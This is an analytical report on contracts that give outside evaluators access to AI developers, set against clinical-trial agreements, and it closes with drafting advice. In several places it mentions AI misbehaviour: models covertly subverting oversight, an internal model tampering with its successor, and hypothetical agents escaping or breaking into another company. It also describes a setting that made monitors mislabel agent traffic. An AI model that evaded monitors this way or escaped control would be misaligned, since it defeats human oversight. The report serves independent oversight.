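OpenAI took almost twice as long as Anthropic, but the two counts end at different points, so they don't show that Anthropic's lawyers work twice as fast. METR was already at work when Anthropic made its announcement, so the parties had signed by day 33 at the latest. When OpenAI announced its agreements, Transluce still had to wait about two more weeks for access.

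The companies may also have been at different stages when the counts began. Amodei made his pledge in a prepared essay that named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator, so Anthropic could have begun talking to METR before September 12. If it did, 33 days understates how long Anthropic needed. Altman responded within hours and probably had less ready.

OpenAI also had more to negotiate. By September 22 it had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That left 55 days to turn them into arrangements with four organizations, each studying something different. If OpenAI waited until all four were ready, the 65 days are the length of its slowest negotiation. In the middle of this period, OpenAI fired the researcher who had been METR's technical contact, which probably made the talks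 with METR harder.

Both companies had also worked with their evaluators before. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year. Apollo Research had stress-tested the training that OpenAI uses to discourage scheming, and METR had just investigated the Hugging Face incident. Their lawyers had presumably already agreed on much of the confidentiality wording. An evaluator new to both companies would probably wait longer.

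Broad access took about one to two months to arrange, even with a familiar partner and a public promise from the chief executive. METR's entire Hugging Face investigation took 28 days from agreement to publication. So a company that waited for an incident before negotiating access this broad could still be negotiating when a quick, narrow investigation would have finished.

### What each agreement covers

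In the table, a dash means that a term is unconfirmed, and not necessarily that the parties have kept it secret.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Goodfire | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Assessment of Anthropic's risks | Whether models covertly subvert oversight | Models' internals during training | Misbehavior in one training run; a test of monitoring | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations |
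| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | — | — | Six weeks |
| Payment | None, under METR's policy | — | — | None, under METR's policy | None; OpenAI covers computing |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | Some findings; mainly for OpenAI's researchers | — | Transluce has editorial control, but not over results on internal-only models |
| Withholding evidence | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | — | — | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information |
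| Early termination | — | — | — | — | Not covered in Transluce's announcement |

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). That comparison is more useful in a contract than "employee-like", because employees such as recruiters and training engineers can see very different things.

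OpenAI instead gave each evaluator its own subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will look for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will examine whether training rewards such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal them. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised selected models, saved versions from partway through training, relevant training data, and the behaviors its monitors have flagged. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes these terms at length.

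METR's first assessment will cover only OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that it "intends" to conduct two assessments with METR and has only "preliminarily agreed" to the second, a test of OpenAI's monitoring. So OpenAI and METR still had some negotiating to do on day 65.

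Dividing the work this way shortens each contract, gives engineers fewer systems to open up, and lets a small team study one subject properly. But someone has to choose the subjects before the evaluators arrive. If the worst problem is in a training run nobody selected, four good evaluators could all miss it.

Transluce can request more access during its work, and OpenAI decides on each request. Transluce will then publish its requests, OpenAI's decisions, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This clause is easy to adopt, and other evaluators should copy it. It doesn't guarantee access, but OpenAI would know that any refusal will be made public.

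### Conversations with employees

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI keeps a list of employees it has approved to speak with Apollo. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

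A list protects the people on it. After the dispute over how Korbak communicated with METR, an employee may feel safer talking to Apollo with written approval. But under this rule, an engineer who isn't on the list, has noticed something worrying and doesn't want a manager to know can't raise it quietly with Apollo. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots", and the most useful employee may be someone nobody thought to list.

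Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the parties call this attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for three weeks in October. Apollo could check the monitoring records and report any gap it found, subject to redaction. If it had no access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to whether the monitor had been off. A plaintiff's lawyer could quote a formal statement confirming the gap, so OpenAI's lawyers may want to soften the wording or refuse to attest. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but perhaps not that a monitor had been off.

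The rule makes sense because employees can misremember, and one person's impression can be wrong. But the agreement should set a deadline for each attestation. Without one, OpenAI could hold up a report as effectively by never answering a request as by refusing it, and Apollo might not be free to describe the silence as a refusal.

### What the public will see

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still remove much of the material that supports them, as it did from METR's November 5 assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, published three weeks after Anthropic announced the team's access.

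METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended on it. It used this right well, listing in a table the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the points where another expert might have read the evidence differently.

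OpenAI will give Transluce at least one model that the company uses only internally, but their agreement doesn't let Transluce publish any results about such models. Apollo Research warns that a misaligned model in internal use might tamper with its successor. If Transluce found something like that, the public would not hear about it from Transluce.

Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside OpenAI's management would see them. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. This protection depends on the committee being willing to act on a report that nobody else can read. Transluce's announcement also leaves open what happens to the restriction if OpenAI later releases the internal model. A negotiator offered this term should ask for the restriction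 to end on the release date.

### Measured against the Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce. Evaluators have an interest in generous terms for themselves, but many signatories are academics who wouldn't benefit directly.

The letter asks for access equivalent to that of a company's own "highly privileged employees", with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties. It defines this as access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments, plus candid one-on-one conversations. Anthropic's arrangement comes close, at least on tools and space. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and a list of approved employees is hard to reconcile with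 candid conversation.

The letter would let companies redact only to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only for a limited time. Anthropic's right to redact the November assessment covered any non-public information. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster, a reason that might well pass the Forum's test as a matter of intellectual property or public safety. But the right is much broader than that reason requires, and a less scrupulous company could use the same wording to remove embarrassing findings. Apollo's agreement is better here because it rules out redacting a finding simply for being unfavorable.

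OpenAI does well at meeting the Forum's call for several evaluators with different expertise. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

Independence is harder to judge. The Forum says that evaluators shouldn't belong to a frontier developer, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is the doubtful case. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. A refused offer doesn't breach the Forum's conditions. But Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That may be very useful to OpenAI, but it is a different service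 from an independent public assessment.

METR has disclosed that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also objects that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The Forum's specific tests don't cover such ties because they concern ownership and money, though the letter also asks evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. So few people are qualified to do the work that a strict ban on friendships might leave nobody to embed. A more practical rule would be to disclose which team members have close ties to the company and keep them off the relevant assessment.

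The letter also asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Transluce refused payment, so OpenAI can't retaliate by cutting off its fees. But OpenAI still has leverage, because the two intend to follow the pilot with a larger assessment in early 2027, on terms they haven't finalized. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report while it negotiates the larger assessment.

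### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, and considers the evaluators credible. But he concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as carrying out the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge, and Mowshowitz sees this as a possible retreat from that stronger promise. He hopes the pilot will lead to employee-level access.

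OpenAI's account is defensible but limited. Anthropic describes the Accord as asking companies to partner with independent evaluators, and OpenAI has done so. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assessment, wrote that assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the researchers' most sensitive models and tools. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

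Although no binding standard exists, the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the company's own protocols for dispute resolution, employee discussions, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI therefore had enough guidance to decide how much access to give. Mowshowitz is right that it gave less than Altman promised, judging by Transluce's announcement and Apollo's limits on conversations. That could change in 2027, and the follow-up with Transluce will be an early indication of whether it does.

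The shortfall also affects the comparison of speeds, because OpenAI took 65 days to agree to something narrower than its pledge. Nobody knows how long it would take to agree to what Altman described.

### Access and evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) argues that more access doesn't automatically produce better information for the public, and discusses how to make the promised access useful. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

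Cotra (2026) makes a fuller version of the argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works for METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims because most are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then form their own views, and readers could tell a tough evaluator from an overly friendly one.

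Cotra also expects companies to learn from one another's safety practices this way, since competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private. Such sharing conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment. A description of how a company monitors its AI agents could help a rival make its own agents safer, but if it shows how the company uses those agents in research, it could also help the rival build stronger models sooner. An agreement can't remove this conflict, but it can require the company to explain each redaction, so that a general worry about competitors isn't enough to justify removing a safety method that others could use.

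Cotra accepts that complete openness isn't possible. For the Hugging Face report, she and her co-investigators published an appendix on their methods but not the prompts or code for the analysis. Repeating a test is even harder when it involves an unreleased model that only one team has seen. An access agreement could require the developer to keep the tested version for a year, so a second evaluator could rerun the test if someone disputed the result. Storage would cost little compared with training the model, though the developer would have to keep the copy secure.

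### If an incident happens next

Under Amodei's pledge, an embedded evaluator's job includes reporting incidents, and the Forum's letter calls for embedded evaluators to assess any significant incident of real-world harm. If Anthropic's agents broke into another company, six METR employees would already have equipment, accounts and a signed contract. They would still need the right logs, but they wouldn't have to negotiate an NDA first.

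At OpenAI, whether an existing agreement covered an incident would depend on the date and the model. Suppose agents escape in February 2027. Transluce's six weeks will have ended in mid-January, and its follow-up agreement may or may not be ready. Apollo's four months would run until mid-March if they started when it announced the pilot, and its work on internal use might cover the incident if OpenAI agreed that it was within scope. METR would have a claim to the records only if the agents came from the training run it was studying. OpenAI could easily need a new agreement even with three experienced evaluators.

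Access can also end when an evaluator most needs it. Gyges complained in September, before Anthropic announced any terms, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The comparison with banking supervisors fails here, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Transluce's announcement covers staffing, computing, disputes and redactions, but not how either side could end the pilot early. An evaluator should ask for at least 30 days' notice, with continued access to records during that time, which would be just enough for an investigation as long as METR's.

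## What medicine shows about contracts agreed in advance

AI developers and evaluators have signed too few agreements, and published too few dates, for anyone to measure whether negotiating in advance saves time, but medical researchers have timed more than a thousand contracts. The sponsor of a medical trial (usually the drug's maker, sometimes a university) signs a clinical trial agreement with each participating hospital. A large trial can involve more than a hundred hospitals. For over 20 years, governments, companies and hospitals have tried to replace these separate negotiations with standard contracts.

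### How long trial contracts take

Kiriakis, Gaich and colleagues (2013), in *Observational Study of Contracts Processing at 29 CTSA Sites*, timed contracts at 29 US research centers. The two sides took 55 days on average to agree on terms and 103 days to sign. The median time to signing was 34 days at the fastest center and 197 at the slowest. Other studies found longer delays. In nine North American heart trials, the median contract took 143 days to sign, according to *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance*. In a stroke trial in nine European countries, contracts took a median of 194 days, longer than any other single step, according to *Regulatory delays in a multinational clinical stroke trial*.

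Hospitals and sponsors told CTTI, a US group that works to make clinical trials more efficient, that the delay often comes from clauses on indemnities, intellectual property, publication, confidentiality, and who pays if a patient is injured. CTTI's working group nonetheless decided that simplifying budgets would be easier than simplifying contracts and might achieve more.

One remedy is a master agreement, medicine's version of a standing agreement. A sponsor and a hospital settle the legal terms once, and each new trial then needs only a short letter with its protocol and budget. *Collaboration in Action* (Tran, Bowman-Carpio and colleagues, 2017) compared new contracts at five University of California campuses. Agreeing on terms took an average of 39 days with a master agreement and 73 without, or 47% less time. The comparison was not randomized, and sponsors with master agreements each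 brought the campuses about three times as many contracts as other sponsors did, so some of the difference may come from familiarity between sponsor and campus.

Work doesn't necessarily start sooner when the parties agree on terms sooner. In Kiriakis and colleagues' study, master agreements cut the time to agree on terms by 33 days but didn't significantly reduce the time to signing. UIDP, a university–industry partnership that promotes standard contracts, cites a fall from 103 days to 73 with a master agreement, but the difference could be due to chance.

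The California data suggest why. In 86% of 581 new contracts, the lawyers finished the legal terms no later than their colleagues finished other work, such as the ethics review or the budget. Faster legal review alone would probably have let few of those trials start sooner. The campuses' contracting directors led this study and had an interest in showing that their offices weren't the bottleneck, but the result fits what Kiriakis and colleagues found.

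### A standard text that users may change

Each pair of parties has to negotiate its own master agreement, which can take months or years, and some of these agreements expire after three to five years. The Accelerated Clinical Trial Agreement (ACTA) is a single text that any US hospital and sponsor can adopt. *Quantitative assessment of the impact of standard agreement templates* (Lawrence, Bruce and colleagues, 2023) describes how experts from 25 academic institutions wrote it with advice from drug companies. They listed 28 common terms, ranked them by difficulty, and based the ACTA on the wording that both sides usually accepted after several rounds of bargaining. The group published it in October 2014, after a pilot with five trials at about 40 hospitals.

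By 2023 more than 350 organizations had registered to accept the ACTA without revision, but registering doesn't oblige anyone to use it. In a survey covering 2015 to 2017, 55 organizations reported using it only about 90 times, with an average saving of 40 days. A later survey went to 13 institutions that had helped draft the agreement. Seven sent complete data, covering 122 uses between 2019 and 2021, with an average saving of 55 days. These savings are large, but they come from a few enthusiastic institutions reporting their own results, and the parties may have chosen the ACTA for contracts that would have been easy anyway.

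Many users rewrite the text anyway, most often the section on inventions. The Mayo Clinic and the University of Utah used modified versions 66 times between 2019 and 2021. These took an average of 28 days at Mayo and 58 at Utah. Lawrence and colleagues see this as a partial success, because the parties argue about a few terms instead of the whole contract. Most institutions don't track their modified versions, so nobody knows how common they are nationally.

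Even when the parties leave a template contract unchanged, they still have to resolve issues specific to each project. Lawrence and colleagues also followed six trials that used a related template for federally funded research. The median negotiation took 41 to 46 days in three of the trials. It took 109 and 151 days in the two slowest, because hospitals in one were worried about the version of the drug and the other needed an attachment on European privacy law.

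### A standard text that users may not change

Britain's health department and drug industry published their first model trial agreement in 2003. For years its use was optional, and hospitals and companies often edited it. Since October 2018, NHS England has required English hospitals to use the unmodified text for company-sponsored trials. Under the *Guidance on the use of Model Clinical Trial Agreement (mCTA)* (2026), users fill in marked blanks and choose between printed options. Any other change in England or Wales needs a waiver, which officials grant only in exceptional circumstances. A waiver may also work against the sponsor, because the hospital can then propose its own changes.

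Some of the bargaining shifted to price and other costs. Hospitals and companies could still negotiate price until a national review fixed that too, and they kept negotiating costs the review didn't cover, such as travel and archiving. In 2025 officials added those costs to the fixed contract and issued a non-disclosure agreement that can't be modified, according to the UK government's *Transforming the UK clinical research system* (2025). All English hospital trusts now accept the national price.

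The average time to set up a commercial trial in the UK fell from about 250 days to 169, and then to 122 in the six months to March 2026, according to pharmaphorum's *UK says it has hit target on commercial trial set-up times*. But these figures cover the whole set-up, and the fixed contract was only one of several reforms, so its share of the reduction is unknown. Public figures on waivers are also hard to find.

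The Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement (UBMTA) covers a much simpler exchange, in which one laboratory sends another a cell line or a piece of DNA. The US National Institutes of Health published it in 1995, and hundreds of institutions, mostly universities and other nonprofits, have signed it. Each signs once and then needs only a short letter for each shipment. There seem to be no good measurements of how much time this saves or how often institutions insist on their own terms instead.

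Standard agreements for transferring materials are widely adopted, but institutions still haggle over terms. *Provenance and risk in transfer of biological materials* says that convoluted negotiations dominate even straightforward transfers, and attributes this to institutions' exaggerated fear of liability. Bubela, Guebert and Mishra (2015), in *Use and Misuse of Material Transfer Agreements*, argue that a simple agreement would be enough for most research that isn't yet close to a product. Standard terms also go out of date. *Opening options for material transfer* points out that the existing frameworks date from before gene synthesis and widespread use of the web. An official group considers changes to the British model agreements every six months, which should help to keep them current.

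### Supply contracts for an influenza pandemic

The World Health Organization (WHO) has tried to settle contracts before an emergency. For decades, countries had sent it influenza samples, which drug companies could use to make vaccines. In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1, a dangerous bird flu, and it withheld them for most of 2007. According to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, Indonesia was reacting to an Australian company's development of a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia objected that poorer countries supplied the viruses for free and then couldn't afford the resulting products.

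WHO's member states began work on new rules that May. Developing countries wanted a binding right to vaccines in return for samples, and wealthy countries resisted. A different influenza virus, H1N1, caused a pandemic in 2009 during the talks, but the talks still ended without agreement. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* notes that the outbreak didn't change either side's position. Affected countries shared their H1N1 samples without being promised vaccines in return, so the wealthy countries had little reason to concede.

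The member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011, four years after they began work on it. One standard agreement covers transfers between laboratories in WHO's network. Under another, a vaccine manufacturer that wants samples makes a legally binding commitment to WHO. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* explains that manufacturers typically promise to give WHO at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, or to reserve that share for WHO at affordable prices. Until a pandemic starts, the stockpile consists only of these promises.

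These supply promises appear to be untested. The last influenza pandemic began before the framework existed, and the framework doesn't cover Covid-19, which isn't caused by an influenza virus. In a severe pandemic, a government might ban vaccine exports until its own citizens had been vaccinated, whatever a manufacturer had promised WHO.

The framework's definition of biological materials also leaves out genetic sequence data, as *Navigating the policy landscape* explains. A company that can design a vaccine from a published sequence may therefore never need to request a sample or sign the agreement. The framework's drafters could have narrowed this gap.

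### Covid-19 trials

Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments for patients in hospital with Covid-19, enrolled its first patient ten days after its investigators began drafting the protocol. They started the draft on March 9, 2020, and submitted it for approval on March 13. By the end of the month they had recruited 151 patients at 30 hospitals, according to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*.

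Some of this speed came from earlier preparation. A national research network already supported trials in hospitals across the country. RECOVERY's investigators also borrowed their approach from a 1980s heart trial that kept the work of enrolling each patient to a minimum, as *Large simple randomized controlled trials* describes. The rest came from the emergency response, in which regulators cut approvals from months to days and the government ordered its health data agency to share confidential patient records for Covid-19 work.

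RECOVERY had both advantages, so its results can't show how much each one helped. REMAP-CAP, a trial of pneumonia treatments that began in 2016 and added Covid-19 treatments in 2020, provides a better comparison. *Hurdles for the Delivery of Multinational Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Hout, Mouncey and colleagues, 2025) examined 257 of the trial's contracts with European hospitals. The table shows median times in days.

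| Step | UK before Covid-19 | UK during Covid-19 | Other countries before | Other countries during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the contract | 196 | 5 | 224 | 183 |
| Approve a treatment protocol | 19 | 8 | 109 | 115 |
| Enroll the first patient after approval | Not measured | 26 | Not measured | 116 |

British hospitals already had standard contracts before 2020, but they still negotiated changes, and signing took more than six months. The 2018 ban on changes covered only company-sponsored trials, so it didn't apply to REMAP-CAP, which a university hospital sponsored. Other European countries kept negotiating during the pandemic, and their signing times hardly improved. In Germany the median rose from 286 days to 379, though the data came from few hospitals. So neither a standard text nor an emergency was enough by itself to make signing faster.

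In 2020 the UK government gave selected trials priority and adopted a firm policy against changing their contracts. The median time to sign fell by 97%. Because both measures began together, it isn't possible to tell from the data how much each contributed. The group of hospitals also changed, with only 15 British hospitals starting contracts before the pandemic and 132 during it. Having a standard text probably helped too, because it is hard to ban changes to a contract before it has been written.

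Contracts accounted for only part of the difference. REMAP-CAP has a core protocol and adds each group of treatments as an appendix, so its investigators don't have to design a new trial each time. Regulators still had to approve every appendix. France approved one on steroids within six days, while Italy rejected the same appendix once and took 642 days to approve it. Dutch rules also delayed treatments after approval by requiring new labels, even for drugs as familiar as aspirin.

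The British speed of 2020 didn't last. *Commercial clinical trials in the UK*, an independent review for the government (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), described trial set-up and approval as "slow and bureaucratic". The research network and the model contracts were still in place, but the emergency was over. This suggests that much of the speed in 2020 came from the priority trials were given during the emergency.

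### Where the comparison with AI holds

Clinical trial agreements and AI evaluation agreements contain similar clauses. Four of the five topics that CTTI heard about (indemnities, intellectual property, publication and confidentiality) also take up much of the negotiation between AI developers and evaluators. The fifth, payment for injured patients, resembles the question of who pays if an AI agent escapes during a test. Because these disputes recur with each project, drafters could follow the ACTA group's approach and start from the compromises that the two sides usually reach. Most AI agreements are secret, however, so drafters would first need access to them.

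AI evaluations are also similar enough to reuse contract terms, but there are far fewer of them. The five California campuses signed 581 new trial contracts in about 18 months, whereas METR lists 12 evaluation reports done in partnership with companies over more than three years. Suppose a master agreement takes 180 days to negotiate and saves 34 days per project, the difference Tran and colleagues found. The parties would need six projects to save more time than they spent negotiating, which would take six years for an evaluator that tests one model a year. This delay matters less for incidents, because the parties can negotiate when nothing is urgent and save the 34 days when an incident occurs.

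Having few frontier developers helps, because a standard text needs the consent of perhaps half a dozen companies rather than hundreds of hospitals. But each refusal matters more, because a sponsor can replace a hospital that rejects the ACTA, while an evaluator that wants to examine OpenAI's agents can't examine Google's instead.

Medicine and AI differ most in the companies' incentives. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until it has tested it, and Lawrence and colleagues cite estimates that contract delays cost a sponsor $600,000 to $8 million a day, so the company wants the hospital to sign quickly. Except where the European code of practice applies, an AI developer loses little from a slow contract because it can usually release its model anyway.

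The British ban on changes worked because the health service could bind its own hospitals, and companies needed their patients. No evaluator has that kind of power over a developer, but governments could acquire it by making outside testing a condition of release.

An AI developer is in some ways more like Indonesia in 2006, because it has something that others need to study and can withhold access until it likes the terms. WHO eventually offered countries a share of the vaccines in return for their samples. Evaluators can offer developers credibility and expert advice, which a company may value before a launch but could easily give up after an embarrassing incident.

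## Drafting a standing agreement and testing whether it works

An evaluator should ask for a standing agreement before anything goes wrong, because a developer's interest in outside evaluators can vanish after an incident. However, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers and evaluators almost always negotiate contracts one at a time and keep the terms confidential.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) make the fullest published proposal for agreeing terms in advance in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They recommend settling access, security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection before the work begins. They argue that an evaluator who already has a signed contract and some experience of a company's systems could investigate an incident sooner.

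Experience with a company's systems may matter as much as the contract. During its exercise inside Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting made the company's software mislabel its agents' traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an investigator who arrived after an incident could easily have missed it.

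Other proposals address parts of the same problem. METR's July 2026 plan deals with incident investigations, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter sets minimum conditions for embedding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds a design in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. All of these describe what an agreement should achieve, but a negotiator still has to write the clauses.

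### Permission or obligation

The most important choice is whether the developer must grant access or may simply consider it. Under a permissive framework, the two sides can sign task orders, the short documents that start each project, but neither has to. Under a binding framework, the developer must provide specified access by a set time once a specified event occurs. US government purchasing uses both kinds. A basic ordering agreement sets terms for future orders but isn't itself a contract, whereas an indefinite-quantity contract commits the government to buy, and the supplier to provide, at least a minimum amount.

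Developers' lawyers will prefer an agreement that permits outside work to one that requires it, because they can't know in advance how burdensome an obligation would be. Evaluators may accept a purely permissive agreement because it is much easier to get, but it saves only drafting time. If METR had held one in July 2026, OpenAI could still have refused the Hugging Face investigation, and could have done so sooner.

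A workable compromise is to make a small, fixed package of access obligatory in defined emergencies and leave every other project to mutual consent. An invented clause might read:

> If a trigger occurs, the developer will give the evaluator the records in Schedule B and supervised use of the models involved, starting within five days. The developer may withhold an item only if providing it would break the law or create a specific security danger, and must give its reason in writing. The evaluator may publish the fact of any refusal and the general reason for it. For all other projects, either side may decline a task order.

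A court is unlikely to enforce this clause within five days, and a nonprofit that loses access would struggle to prove a financial loss. The practical sanction is publicity, so the evaluator needs the right to report a refusal. The developer's lawyers may worry that a refusal would look like an admission of guilt, but they can reduce that risk by giving a good reason in writing.

### The master contract

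The master contract should contain the terms that don't depend on the project, and a provision that task orders can't weaken them. Without that provision, a lawyer can reopen the publication clause every time someone wants to run a test.

The parties have to choose between one definition of confidential information for all projects and a new one in each task order. A single definition saves time, but the developer may fear that an emergency will expose information nobody thought to protect, such as a customer's files. The contract can let a task order add specific categories to a single definition, as long as these never include the evaluator's own findings.

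Of the four publication terms described earlier, confidentiality review with a deadline is the realistic one to seek. Drafters could start with the wording in Amodei's September essay. As Charnock and colleagues summarize it, a developer could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding that is merely unfavorable. "Commercially sensitive" could still cover almost anything a company dislikes, so the contract should give examples of what qualifies.

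Developers may also want time to fix a problem before the public hears about it. Constantin reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include this request. It is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could soon exploit, but nobody knows how long it takes to fix deception in a model. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises developers advance notice of serious security vulnerabilities, which must be clearly defined, exploitable in the near term and technically fixable. It puts most problems with a model's behavior in a separate category. A standing agreement could allow a repair period only for vulnerabilities, with a fixed end date.

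Liability caps need more care in a standing agreement than in a single contract because several projects may run under the same terms. The nonprofit with $400,000 in reserves and a $250,000 cap on accidental disclosure could owe $1 million if the cap applies to each task order and one stolen laptop exposes files from four projects. If the cap applies to each year, the nonprofit owes at most $250,000 and survives even if its insurer refuses to pay. The developer can fairly reply that four projects expose four times as much information. It could ask the nonprofit to delete old files sooner, which would protect its secrets better than a claim against an organization with little money.

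Intellectual property terms are easier to settle if the contract separates tools from results. An evaluator may build a transcript-search tool during one project and need it at another developer a month later, so the evaluator should keep ownership of its tools and test questions. The developer can receive a permanent license to use the results internally for safety work. Some developers will want to own everything they helped produce, but an evaluator that agrees to this may have to rebuild its methods for every client.

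### The security schedule

A schedule is an attachment that the parties can update without renegotiating the contract. The security schedule should name the types of data an evaluator may handle, where that data may be stored and who checks the controls. Naming the data types avoids confusion over access levels, which Hurel and colleagues recommend addressing with a common vocabulary.

The main choice is whether the evaluator works on its own systems or the developer's. Using the developer's systems is quicker to approve, but the developer then holds the evidence and may be able to watch the evaluator work. Charnock and colleagues describe a middle course, in which the evaluator uses company-managed devices and an agreed procedure governs who holds its notes. One version is escrow, where a third party keeps the notes. For an emergency, the developer's systems are probably better, but only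 the security team should be able to read logs of the evaluator's activity, and a copy of the evidence should stay in escrow even after the project ends.

The schedule also becomes outdated. A yearly review can replace the full questionnaire if the evaluator reports breaches and major changes as they happen. The developer will reasonably want to suspend access after a serious breach, but the suspension should cover only the affected systems. Otherwise, a stolen key for a public model could stop an unrelated investigation.

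### People cleared in advance

Security staff prefer to approve named individuals, while evaluators prefer approval for roles because people resign, fall ill and go on holiday. Approving people by name is probably unavoidable when the work involves a company's most sensitive systems. Transluce had to let OpenAI approve its embedded staff, whom OpenAI can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A standing agreement should limit the grounds for rejection to those three concerns and set a deadline, perhaps 10 business days, so that a developer can't quietly exclude a critic by never finishing the check.

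The list should be longer than the team. Suppose an emergency needs three people, and each person on the list has a 60% chance of being free at short notice. If the list has only three names, all of them will be free 22% of the time. With six names, at least three will be free 82% of the time, and with ten, 99%. The real odds are somewhat worse because people tend to be away at the same times, such as August.

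A nonprofit with eight staff can't list ten of its own people, so the agreement needs to let it add outside experts, as METR did with Greenblatt. Those experts should pass the same checks and sign the same terms as staff before anyone needs their help.

Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. Some developers will also ask for a cooling-off period, during which an evaluator's staff can't join a competitor. OpenAI includes such periods in its protocols. Charnock and colleagues cite a US precedent that bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work from a bank they supervised. The restriction protects secrets and discourages evaluators from writing gentle reports in the hope of a job. It burdens young researchers, whose careers depend on changing jobs within a small industry. A few months may be enough for someone who saw only transcripts,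 and a year may be reasonable for someone who saw training methods.

### The one-page task order

If the other documents do their job, the task order only has to say what is new. For an incident, an invented one might read:

> This is task order 4 under the agreement of January 12, 2027. It was triggered when an agent entered another company's systems on March 3. The evaluator will examine what the agents did, how they reasoned about it, and whether similar behavior occurred earlier. Three people from the cleared list will start work on March 5, with the access set out in the emergency package in Schedule B. The draft report is due 28 days after the evaluator receives the full records. This order does not change the master contract.

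Starting the 28 days when the records arrive prevents slow delivery, such as METR's wait for transcripts at OpenAI, from shortening the investigation.

Questions based on specific claims, as in Apollo Research's design, make it clear to both sides when the work is finished. But Cotra finds most such claims too vague to test, and adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra's objection is more persuasive for incidents, because the parties won't yet know which claims have failed. The task order should therefore give the evaluator the right to follow unexpected findings and request more records. Developers will fear that the work could expand indefinitely, so the order also needs an end date that can be extended only if both sides agree.

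### Triggers and deadlines

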